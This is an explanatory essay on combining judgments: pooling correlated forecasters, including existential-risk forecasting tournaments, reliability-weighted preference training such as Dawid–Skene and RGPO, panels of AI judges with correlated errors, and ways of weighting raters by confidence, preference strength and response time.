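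A better approach is to treat the bots as one bloc and the people as another, as Shapley and Grofman suggested for voters who err together. If the ten people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to 2.70 independent forecasters, while the 100 bots are equivalent to 1.66. If each bot is also as accurate as each person and the two blocs' errors are unrelated, the best weights are 62% for the people and 38% for the bots. More accurate bots should get more weight, but adding another thousand copies should barely change the weights.

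The pooler has to estimate these correlations from resolved questions, and the blocs will overlap. A bot that looks up betting odds, for example, repeats human judgments that the pooler may already have counted. Agreement between AI systems is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander asked two commercial systems how likely the rate of common colds was to halve by 2040. One gave 7%, the other gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The human's answer is probably the more useful confirmation, since the two AI systems may have used similar reasoning and sources.

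### From next year's benchmarks to 2100

All of these records come from questions that resolved within a few years. In March 2022, before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and short-run events that can stand in for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

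The tournament's results support the warning. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views on long-run risks. The most accurate quarter of participants did not favour high or low estimates of those risks. One reason is that the people most and least worried about AI gave similar answers on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two people make the same forecast for 2024, the outcome can't show which of them is right about 2100.

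The risk of extinction depends on how soon powerful AI arrives and what it does afterwards, and the experts' better results on AI progress are relevant to the first part. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times after it. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous such AI would be, which forecasts of MATH scores don't test.

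LEAP's later results also show that experts think catastrophe is more likely if AI progresses faster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Someone who trusts the experts' danger estimates but thinks they underestimate progress should move towards the higher figure.

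*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for the long-run disagreement. The participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views, and who do so more freely when no result will embarrass them soon. The pattern could also come from a sincere belief that the danger begins only once AI is much more capable, so it isn't a good reason to dismiss the high estimates.

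### Scoring people before 2100

Nobody can score an extinction forecast in time to use the result, and a winning bet on extinction would be worthless. The tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecast for each question and also predicted the forecasts of the other superforecasters and experts. More accurate predictions earned higher scores. For example, someone who expected the median forecast for AI extinction to be 0.5% among superforecasters and 2% among experts would have scored well, while someone who expected 5% and 10% would have scored badly.

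Reciprocal scoring rates people on how well they predict others' answers, in the hope that those who understand others' reasoning well enough to do this will also judge the question itself well. Hadshar reports some evidence that people with good reciprocal scores also make accurate short-run forecasts, but nobody knows whether the same holds for long-run forecasts.

Weighting forecasters by these scores would change the headline estimate more than any choice between the groups. Among the top fifth by reciprocal score, the median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts. Pooling these medians equally in log odds gives about 0.15%, roughly a seventh of the 1.1% from pooling the two full groups.

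Sixteen superforecasters and five experts are a small sample for that conclusion. The superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, since both groups predicted the experts equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another, so they may have known their friends' opinions better without knowing more about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, which lowers a reciprocal score whether or not the worry is justified.

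Like the peer scores used to find good forecasters before results are in, reciprocal scoring can't reward someone for being right when the crowd is wrong. In 2022, a person who foresaw how fast AI would improve at mathematics, and assumed that other informed people did too, would have scored badly for that assumption. People can also easily confuse a prediction about opinions with one about events. Expecting 23% of a panel to call progress rapid is different from thinking there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe how the institute corrected its first report after such a mistake, over a question that asked panelists what the panel itself would later say.

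The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, and one of them could shift the weights considerably. It is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligent AI, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.

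## Does weighting raters by reliability improve preference training?

Unlike a forecast, a preference label has no later outcome to check it against. A developer who wants to give reliable raters more weight therefore has to estimate their reliability from the labels themselves, in practice by measuring how much raters agree with one another.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The standard way to do this is the Dawid–Skene method, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It assumes that every question has a true answer that nobody can see, and that raters err independently. It then runs in a loop:

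1. Guess the true answer to each question, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as an answer key and estimate each rater's error pattern, meaning how often the rater gives each label when each answer is true.
3. Use the error patterns to recalculate how probable each answer is.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Let $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ be the chance that rater $j$ gives label $k$ when the true answer is $t$, and let $\pi_t$ be the share of questions whose true answer is $t$. If rater $j$ gave question $i$ the label $y_{ij}$, step 3 gives answer $t$ the probability

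$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'}\pi_{t'}\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

When there are two equally common answers and each rater is equally accurate on both, this method is the same as the log-odds weighting that suits judges of known accuracy, but it uses estimated accuracies.

Suppose three raters answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. They all agree on 60. Rater 3 disagrees with the other two on 30, rater 2 on six and rater 1 on four. Measured against the majority answer, rater 1 is 96% accurate, rater 2 is 94% and rater 3 is 70%. Given these accuracies, the majority answer has only a 60% chance of being right on the four questions where rater 1 is outvoted, because one of its two votes comes from the least accurate rater. This lowers the accuracy estimates for raters 2 and 3, which lowers the majority answer's chance again. Repeating the calculation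 until the estimates stop changing gives accuracies of 98%, 92% and 67%, and the majority answer's chance falls to 34%, so rater 1's answer is now preferred on those four questions.

### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied this loop to preference training. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), allows three answers to each comparison: the first reply is better, the second is better, or they tie. RGPO keeps the most probable answer and drops the comparison if that answer is a tie, because training needs a winner. It also scores each rater's reliability as their average estimated accuracy over the three answers.

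RGPO works with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a kind of preference training that needs no separate reward model. DPO adjusts the chatbot directly, so that chosen replies become more probable and rejected ones less probable than they were at the start. RGPO multiplies each comparison's contribution to the loss by a weight $\tilde s$:

$$L = -\tilde s\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{P(y_w)}{P_0(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{P(y_l)}{P_0(y_l)}\right)$$

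$y_w$ is the chosen reply and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $P$ is the probability the chatbot now gives a reply, $P_0$ is the probability it gave at the start, and $\beta$ is a constant. $\sigma$ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model, and each reply's score is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of $P$ to $P_0$.

The weight depends on how strongly reliable raters agree. RGPO adds up the reliability scores on each side, ignoring tie votes, and calculates the entropy $H$ of the split, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the sides are equal. The default weight is then

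$$\tilde s = \tfrac12\left(\tanh(1-H)+1\right)$$

For four raters of equal reliability, this weighting gives a unanimous vote a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one vote 0.59 and an even split 0.50. If the lone dissenter has a reliability of 0.4 and the others have 0.7, the weight of the three-to-one vote rises to 0.68. The weighting is fairly mild, since an even split still counts for more than half as much as a unanimous vote.

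Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on two public datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons, with about four labels each, from 227 raters, some of them subject experts. HelpSteer2 has 11,824 comparisons. They trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. The baseline models were trained with equal votes. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, an AI judge compared each model's replies with those of an older version of GPT-4. The table shows the percentage of these comparisons each model won.

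| Dataset and training | Llama, equal votes | Llama, RGPO | Qwen, equal votes | Qwen, RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 36.9 | – | 74.4 | – |
| MultiPref, DPO | 43.7 | 46.6 | 78.2 | 77.1 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 36.1 | 37.6 | 82.8 | 85.2 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 51.9 | 53.1 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 35.0 | 36.7 | 74.8 | 76.9 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 6.1 | 26.1 | 56.7 | 64.9 |
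| HelpSteer2, IPO | 40.0 | 41.8 | 76.4 | 78.5 |

They also used AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 requests with an AI judge, and calculated win rates with and without a correction for the judge's bias toward long replies. RGPO raised 32 of the 36 total results, 15 by a statistically significant margin, and lowered the other four, all on Qwen.

The gains are real but smaller than the best figures suggest. Ten of the 15 significant gains came with SimPO, and six of those were on HelpSteer2, where SimPO with equal votes had made both models worse than they were before training. RGPO recovered some of the loss, but in five of those six cases the model still scored lower than before training. The rise from 43.7% to 46.6% for Llama with DPO came from the best of six settings for how sharply the weight responds to agreement. All six settings beat equal votes, by 1.6 points on average, and the other five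 scored between 44.3% and 46.2%.

Most of the improvement came from re-estimating the labels. When Huang and colleagues kept the new labels but removed the agreement weights, Llama scored 45.4%. When they kept the weights but used equal votes to choose the winners, it scored 42.5%, below ordinary DPO.

It is less clear that RGPO works by finding good raters. In MultiPref, the reliability scores averaged 0.65 and mostly fell between 0.5 and 0.8. Huang and colleagues found that scores below 0.4 belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few comparisons. These low scores reflect a lack of data, so a newcomer can lose influence before making many mistakes. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone listed first as one person, everyone listed second as another, and so on. They found systematic differences between these positions, but "rater 1" may be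 a different person from one comparison to the next. RGPO helped on this dataset too, so some of its benefit probably comes from handling disputed comparisons differently, regardless of who the raters are.

### When a minority looks like an error

Suppose ten raters compare brief replies with detailed ones, with each pair shown in random order. Seven raters always prefer the brief reply and three always prefer the detailed one. Each comparison goes to four of the ten, chosen at random. With equal votes, brief replies win 67% of the comparisons, 30% are ties and detailed replies win 3%. Dawid–Skene gives every comparison to the brief reply. It estimates that the seven are right 100% of the time and the three are right 0% of the time.

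The method gives negative weights to judges who are usually wrong, so when one of these three votes for the detailed reply, the vote counts as evidence that the brief reply is better.

Real people are less rigid, so suppose each rater follows their own taste nine times in ten. The seven then have an estimated accuracy of 0.9 and a weight of 2.20, while the three have an accuracy of 0.1 and a weight of −2.20. Suppose also that one of the seven and all three of the minority compare two replies of equal length, one of which recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. All four choose the safe reply. The log odds in its favour are 2.20 − 6.59, or −4.39, which gives the unanimous choice a 1.2% chance of being right. This happens because the method treats the minority's taste for detail as a general tendency to be wrong.

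The labels can't show which group is right. The model fits the data equally well if the three are accurate and the seven are mistaken, because swapping the names of the two hidden answers changes nothing observable. The choice between the two versions has to come from outside the model, usually from the majority. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which uses Dawid–Skene on AI judges, picks the version that agrees better with majority votes. Huang and colleagues write that their hidden preference is a statistical summary and isn't meant to force one objectively correct answer. That description is reasonable, but the calculation still scores people by their distance from that summary.

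Few scores in MultiPref are low enough for votes to count in reverse, so the more likely harm is that a minority's votes count for less. Disputed comparisons can also become ties. Compared with equal voting, RGPO raised the share of ties from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues see the added ties as ambiguous cases that equal voting had forced into a decision. Some of them surely are, but a comparison on which people have strong and opposite preferences can produce the same labels as one where nobody sees much difference. Once RGPO calls it a tie, the chatbot learns nothing from either side. RGPO still records some splits as wins. For example, when two raters preferred one list of ways to keep food warm and two preferred the other, it recorded a win for the first.

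Dropping the extra ties cut the number of MultiPref comparisons used for training by 19%, from 9,177 to 7,424. This accounts for nearly all of the shorter training time that Huang and colleagues present as a gain in efficiency, and may account for some of the accuracy too. They also tried a filter based on raters' stated confidence, which helped less than RGPO. A closer test would keep equal votes and drop the same number of disputed comparisons.

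The benchmarks can't show whether RGPO serves the raters better. An AI judge that favors brief replies will give a higher score to a chatbot trained without the three dissenters, which will look like an improvement in quality. To find out whether the raters got more of what they wanted, a developer could hold back some of each person's labels, train on the rest, and check how often the new chatbot ranks the held-back replies as that person did. The average over all 227 people would show whether the method helps overall, and the results for those with low reliability scores would show whether it serves them worse.

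### Careless raters and consistent dissenters

Some raters are careless, and their labels deserve less weight. Simulations in *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) show how much the Dawid–Skene approach can help when a true answer exists. With no hostile raters, the mean squared error in the scores for AI systems was 0.0020 under majority voting and 0.0014 under Dawid–Skene. When 40% of the raters were hostile, the errors were 0.0084 and 0.0035. Hostile raters had much less effect on the ranking of the systems. Even at 40%, majority voting ranked 98.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 99.7% for Dawid–Skene.

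These simulated raters were designed to be wrong, but with real people a developer has to distinguish carelessness from dissent. One way is to show a rater the same pair twice, some time apart and with the positions swapped. Someone who follows a taste for detail nine times in ten will make the same choice 82% of the time, compared with 50% for a random clicker. If the developer repeats 20 pairs and requires at least 15 matches, 86% of people this consistent will pass, whatever their taste, but only 2% of random clickers will. Swapping positions also catches anyone who always clicks on the left. The PRISM rater who scored one reply at 10, 50 and 100 would have failed a check like this.

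Gold questions, whose answers the developer already knows, catch raters who are consistent but wrong. They work if people with different tastes would accept the same answer. For example, a good gold question might compare two replies of equal length, one of which gets a date wrong. Comparing a brief reply with a detailed one works badly, because a rater can fail for disagreeing with the developer about style.

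In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri and colleagues also keep the probabilities of each item's possible labels after the loop finishes, whereas Dawid–Skene normally ends by giving each item its most probable label. Suppose a reply has a 60% chance of being correct, a 30% chance of being partly correct and a 10% chance of being wrong. With credits of 1, 0.5 and 0, it gets 0.75 instead of a full point. An AI system's score is the average credit of its replies. The estimates also start from a mild assumption about each rater, which keeps a few labels from producing an extreme score.

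A ranking should change little when some raters drop out. Bonagiri and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench, where 65 people had made about 6,700 judgments of six chatbots and were unanimous on only 17% of replies. When the researchers removed raters at random, a chatbot's rank varied with a standard deviation of 0.26 under majority voting, 0.22 under Dawid–Skene and 0.20 under *STABLEVAL*. With all raters included, *STABLEVAL* and majority voting ranked the six chatbots in the same order. On two other datasets, each with two systems, no method's ranking changed. On the smallest dataset, which had 78 ratings from two people, *STABLEVAL* was less stable than majority voting, at 0.59 against 0.50.

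Steadier rankings make an evaluation easier to reproduce, but they aren't necessarily fairer. Ignoring the three raters who like detail, for example, would make the rankings steadier, because it would no longer matter which of them took part. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that models like theirs could obscure genuine minority views.

### Predicting the split instead of the winner

Reliability weights can be used to estimate the distribution of opinion in a population instead of a single true answer. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) takes this distribution as its target. If 70% of people prefer brief replies and 30% prefer detailed ones, the correct result is 70–30, and answers from the minority are as useful for estimating it as answers from the majority.

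Kagrecha and colleagues had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics at family gatherings. They used the answers of up to 18 people to predict the distribution of answers among 19 others. A simple method took the share of people who gave each answer and moved it part of the way towards the usual distribution. The alternative, a small neural network, could learn how each person's answers related to everyone else's.

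The network needed 44% fewer people than the simple method to predict equally well on a five-point scale, and 54% fewer on the 11-point scale. With yes-or-no answers it barely helped, needing about 17 people to match 18. A finer scale helps because it shows how each person uses the scale. If someone who is usually harsh gives a reply 3 out of 5, other people will probably like it. The simple method misses this because it only counts how many people fall above or below each point on the scale.

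RLHF projects often ask raters how strongly they prefer a reply, then reduce the answer to a win or a loss before training. Kagrecha and colleagues estimate what this wastes. When they changed the task to predicting which option other people would prefer, the network still needed 29% fewer people on a five-point scale. The network also needs extra ratings for training, but in their example of 10,000 questions with 20 ratings each, the total would fall from 200,000 to 160,000.

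They did not train a chatbot this way, and their data suited the method unusually well, since all 39 people answered every question. In MultiPref, about four of the 227 raters judged each comparison. A network would have to fill in the missing answers, perhaps from information about the people and the questions, and that could take much more data.

### Panels of AI judges

Developers increasingly use AI models in place of human raters, and it is natural to combine several models and give the more reliable ones more weight. AI judges are cheap enough to label every item, so sparse data is less of a problem when estimating their reliability than it is with human raters. However, the AI judges' errors are far from independent of one another.

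Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key for each item was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39, which by the usual formula makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

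Weighting the judges recovered almost none of the loss. Kohli weighted each judge by its accuracy against the answer key and reached 72.2%. Dawid–Skene, which uses no answer key, fell to 70.7%. Judges that make the same mistake agree with one another, so Dawid–Skene rates them as reliable. This repeats the case of the seven and the three, except that here the seven can be wrong about a fact. Over four sets of questions, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

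Newer models still make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, with a set of smaller open models. On 400 comparisons with known answers, the three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adding other leading models and five small ones raised the panel to the equivalent of 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the original three (91.5% against 93.3%). On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate (71.3% against 68.0%).

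Ignoring shared errors also makes evaluators overconfident. In one set of tests, Hossain and colleagues used ten votes from small models on each of 100 comparisons. Treating all 1,000 votes as separate evidence produced a statistically significant difference between two systems in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each comparison counted as one piece of evidence.

A better approach is to model the errors that judges share. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) weight each pair of judges as well as each judge, so that agreement between two models that usually err together can count for less. They tested six judges on three tasks.

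| Task | Equal votes | Reliability weights | Weights for judges and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Reliability weights gained one to three percentage points over equal votes, and modelling the pairs gained another seven or eight. Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that adding judges can't always make up for the wrong model. Suppose judges nearly always vote together on summaries that contain an error, usually rejecting them but sometimes accepting them, and are more divided on accurate ones. Suppose also that each judge is right more often than not. A rule that assumes independence will still accept a fixed share of the bad summaries however many judges vote, because it treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence. If the rule has learned the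 pattern, it can treat near-unanimity as a warning, and its error rate falls towards zero as more judges vote.

Weighting judges by reliability improves more on a plain average when the judges differ a lot in quality. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) estimates, without human labels, how sharply each AI judge's ratings respond to quality and how leniently it scores. Across 100 random panels of five judges, using these estimates raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.543 for a plain average to 0.568 on news summaries, and from 0.703 to 0.729 on chatbot replies. On translations the gain was only 0.005. Ahn proves, for a simplified model, that the number of items needed to beat a plain average falls with the square of the variation in reliability, so doubling the variation cuts the number needed to a quarter.

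Dawid–Skene did worse than the plain average on all three tasks when it had only 50 items to learn from, but better on all three with the full datasets. On a five-point scale, it estimates 20 numbers for each judge, while Ahn's method treats the scale as ordered and needs only five. Neither method can detect a bias that every judge shares, because both learn only from the judges' ratings.

For that, an evaluator needs some answers from outside the panel. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples, which show how accurate each AI judge is and which judges tend to be wrong on the same examples, as gold questions do for human raters. They also trained a program to choose a voting rule using 100 such examples. It chose a plain majority vote on each of eight new datasets about factual accuracy.

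## Should a confident judgment count for more?

Weighting by track record usually gives a rater the same weight on every item, but people know more about some items than others. A nurse who rates chatbot answers may be sure about a drug dose but only guessing about a tax rule. Weighting by confidence gives her more influence on the dose, and nobody has to test her on either subject.

### What stated confidence adds

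Suppose two judges work independently, and each knows the subject on a random half of the questions. Each is right 90% of the time on that half and 60% of the time on the other, or 75% overall. Weighting them by track record doesn't help, because their records are the same. If they vote equally and toss a coin when they disagree, the pair is also right 75% of the time. But if they state their confidence honestly and the pair follows whoever is surer, it is right 82.5% of the time, because at least one of them knows the subject on three-quarters of the questions.

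If both answers looked equally likely at the start, log odds give the weight for each level of confidence, just as they do for measured accuracy, so 90% gets a weight of 2.20 and 60% gets 0.41. This only works if the judges are calibrated. Someone who says 99% gets a weight of 4.60, enough to outvote eleven people at 60%. If that person's 99% answers are right only 80% of the time, their weight should be 1.39, and four people at 60% should be able to outvote them. Overconfidence does the most damage near the top of the scale, where a few percentage points change the log odds a great deal.

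### Sharing confidence in pairs

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) tested whether people can use each other's confidence in *Optimally interacting minds*. Pairs of volunteers saw two very brief displays of six striped patches, and one patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person decided alone which display contained it. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer, and then learned the correct one. The researchers measured sensitivity by how sharply a person's answers changed as the difference in contrast grew.

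In the first experiment, with 15 pairs of similar ability, the joint answers were more sensitive than the better member's own. The results fit a model in which each person conveys how sure they are and the pair adds the two reports together:

$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two people's sensitivities. Adding the reports adds the sensitivities, while independent noise grows only by a factor of $\sqrt2$. Two equally good observers should therefore be 41% more sensitive together than alone. But if one is a quarter as sensitive as the other, the pair is 12% less sensitive than its better member. The pair matches its better member when the weaker member is $\sqrt2-1$, or about 0.41, times as sensitive as the stronger.

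To test this, Bahrami and colleagues secretly added visual noise to one person's display on some trials. The 11 pairs did no better than their better member, and most pairs in which the weaker member's sensitivity was less than 0.4 times the stronger member's did worse. Someone whose display is mostly noise can still feel sure, and adding up confidence gives that feeling full weight. Confidence weights therefore work best among people of similar ability, and otherwise need to be corrected using track records.

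Two further experiments separated the effects of confidence and feedback. Pairs who saw each other's choices and learned the correct answers, but could not talk, did no better than their better member. Pairs who could talk but never learned the correct answers still outperformed their better member.

### When most people are wrong

Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, found a similar benefit without any conversation. In one study, 38 people did the same visual task alone and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Koriat then matched them into 19 pairs of similar accuracy, adjusted for how each person used the confidence scale, and took the more confident member's answer on each trial. These answers were 69.9% correct, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Choosing the most confident of three people raised the figure to 71.9%.

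This shortcut also depends on people having similar ability. *Does interaction matter?* reports that the shortcut is as accurate as discussion when people are about equally reliable, but less accurate when they aren't. People who discuss a question can also judge how far to trust each other's confidence.

Koriat then analysed judgments about which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, including many comparisons chosen because most people get them wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 39 virtual pairs.

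| Whose answer counts | Most people right | Most people wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The more confident member | 85.9% | 19.9% |
| The better member | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| The less confident member | 79.2% | 31.9% |

On questions that most people got wrong, following the more confident person was the worst of these choices. Koriat argues that people answer from whatever clues come to mind, and feel sure when those clues agree. Since people mostly share the same clues, confidence reflects how popular an answer is. For example, someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia is likely to be more confident than someone who correctly says Canberra.

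With these figures, following the more confident member beats following the better one if at least two-thirds of the questions are ones most people get right. That is probably true of many sets of factual questions, but most people are likely to misjudge chatbot answers that are fluent but false. A developer often can't tell which questions most people get wrong. Litvinova, Herzog and Hertwig (2016) recommend averaging when in doubt, although they tested this on repeated judgments by the same person.

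### The surprisingly popular answer

A developer can sometimes catch these exceptions by asking people to predict how others will answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it is a large and historic city in that state. The minority who know the capital is Harrisburg expect most others to get it wrong. Both groups therefore predict more yes votes than are actually cast, which makes "no" surprisingly popular.

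Confidence did not solve this problem, since people who said yes were about as sure as people who said no. Prelec and colleagues also prove that confidence can fail even when everybody reasons perfectly. They compare the Philadelphia question with another one, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. With the background beliefs they assume, a large group would answer like this:

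| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes share | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Any rule that uses only votes and confidence gives both questions the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. Adding up log odds gives "no" both times. In a group of 90, the 60 yes votes count for 0.69 each, or 41.6 in total, and the 30 no votes count for 1.61 each, or 48.3. The method fails for Columbia because everyone started out thinking the city was probably not the capital. That shared belief is part of each person's confidence, so the sum counts it 90 times. People's predictions of how others will vote show how much of the agreement comes from such shared beliefs.

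Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 questions where people also gave their confidence, it made 36% fewer errors than majority voting and 24% fewer than confidence-weighted voting.

The improvement was only 14% for general knowledge, compared with 48% for state capitals. The general-knowledge study was the only one to use workers from Mechanical Turk, the platform that supplied many of Anthropic's early preference labels. On 81% of its questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%, which gave the rule little chance to overturn the majority. Workers who find the prediction hard may write something near 50%.

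The rule suits questions such as whether a chatbot's answer contains a factual error, but it makes no sense for questions of taste. If people expect 20% of users to prefer an apologetic letter to a firm one and 35% do, the apologetic letter is surprisingly popular, but 65% of users prefer the firm one.

### What "much better" means

Preference labels often come with a rating of strength instead of a probability. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset from Nvidia, raters said whether one reply was "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other.

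A rater who chooses "much better" may be sure which reply is better, may care a lot about the difference, or may use the top of the scale freely. A rater can also be sure that one reply is only slightly better. If two replies recommend different treatments for a serious illness, the rater may have no idea which is right, even though the choice matters a great deal.

Developers have used strength ratings in training in two main ways. Meta's Llama 2, a model from 2023, subtracted a margin $m$ from the difference between the two replies' scores:

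$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(s_{\text{chosen}}-s_{\text{rejected}}-m)$$

With a margin of 3, the reward model has to put the chosen reply three points ahead to get the loss that an ordinary label gives for a tie. The other method multiplies the loss instead:

$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -m\,\log\sigma(s_{\text{chosen}}-s_{\text{rejected}})$$

Here the strength rating is a weight in the usual sense.

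*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on the same data, with strengths of 1, 2 and 3. RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two replies. The model scored 91.5% on it both without strength ratings and with margins, and 92.7% with multipliers. Starting from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings raised the scores to 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7%, in the same order. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

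Developers choose the multiplier for each verbal rating, such as "slightly better" or "much better". *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a scheme that uses multipliers of 1, 3 and 10 for ratings supplied by an AI model. If human raters supplied them, someone who always said "much better" would have ten times the influence of someone who always said "slightly better", even if they felt the same about every reply. Dividing each rater's multipliers by that rater's average would remove this advantage, but also any real difference in how much the two people cared.

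*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) avoids the scale by asking which of two preferences is stronger. A rater might say they prefer A to B more strongly than C to D, and training then uses the gap between C and D as the margin for A and B. One version of the method predicted held-out preferences about eight percentage points more accurately than the nearest alternative. However, the comparisons came from AI-generated scores, so it is still unclear whether people can make them reliably. Even if they can, one person's comparisons don't show whether that person cares more than somebody else does.

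### Separating strength from certainty

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, add a noise level $q$ to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_A-s_B}{q}\right)$$

A vague request might have high noise $q$, which pushes the choice towards 50–50. Doubling both the score difference and the noise leaves the probability unchanged, so choices alone can't show whether people see a big difference or are consistent about a small one. Khorasani and colleagues point out that strength ratings can't distinguish these cases either, since either a larger difference or less noise could produce a stronger rating.

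Their method combines margins with an estimate of $q$ for each request. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and had a separate reward model compare its replies with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO. With fixed margins alone, the Llama model won 54.8% of 800 comparisons. Adding a correction for reply length raised this to 56.6%, and adding the estimated noise levels raised it to 65.3%. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with fixed margins won only 50.6%. These results come from one training run of each kind, but they suggest that strength ratings are more useful when the developer also accounts for how uncertain each request is.

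Khorasani and colleagues also checked whether strong ratings predict agreement. When all the other raters of a pair chose the same reply, the remaining rater agreed 96.4% of the time if the others' preferences were weak and 100% if they were strong. These figures overstate agreement because the dataset includes only the three ratings of each pair that agreed most (*HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025). In the earlier Nvidia dataset, similar filtering raised a measure of agreement from 0.49 to 0.84.

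### How long a choice takes

Response time could reveal the strength of a preference without asking for it. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions, evidence builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold for one option. A strong preference reaches the threshold sooner. If $d$ is the score difference, and the thresholds are at one-half and minus one-half, the chance of each choice follows the Bradley–Terry formula and the average time is

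$$E[T] = \frac{1}{2d}\tanh\frac{d}{2}$$

In one model of how people choose, they pick the better option 98.2% of the time when the score difference is four and 99.97% of the time when it is eight. It would take many choices to distinguish these two rates, but the average decision is about twice as fast with the larger difference. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses this model to show that labels and response times together can recover information about people's preferences that labels alone cannot. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that response times improved results on image-preference benchmarks.

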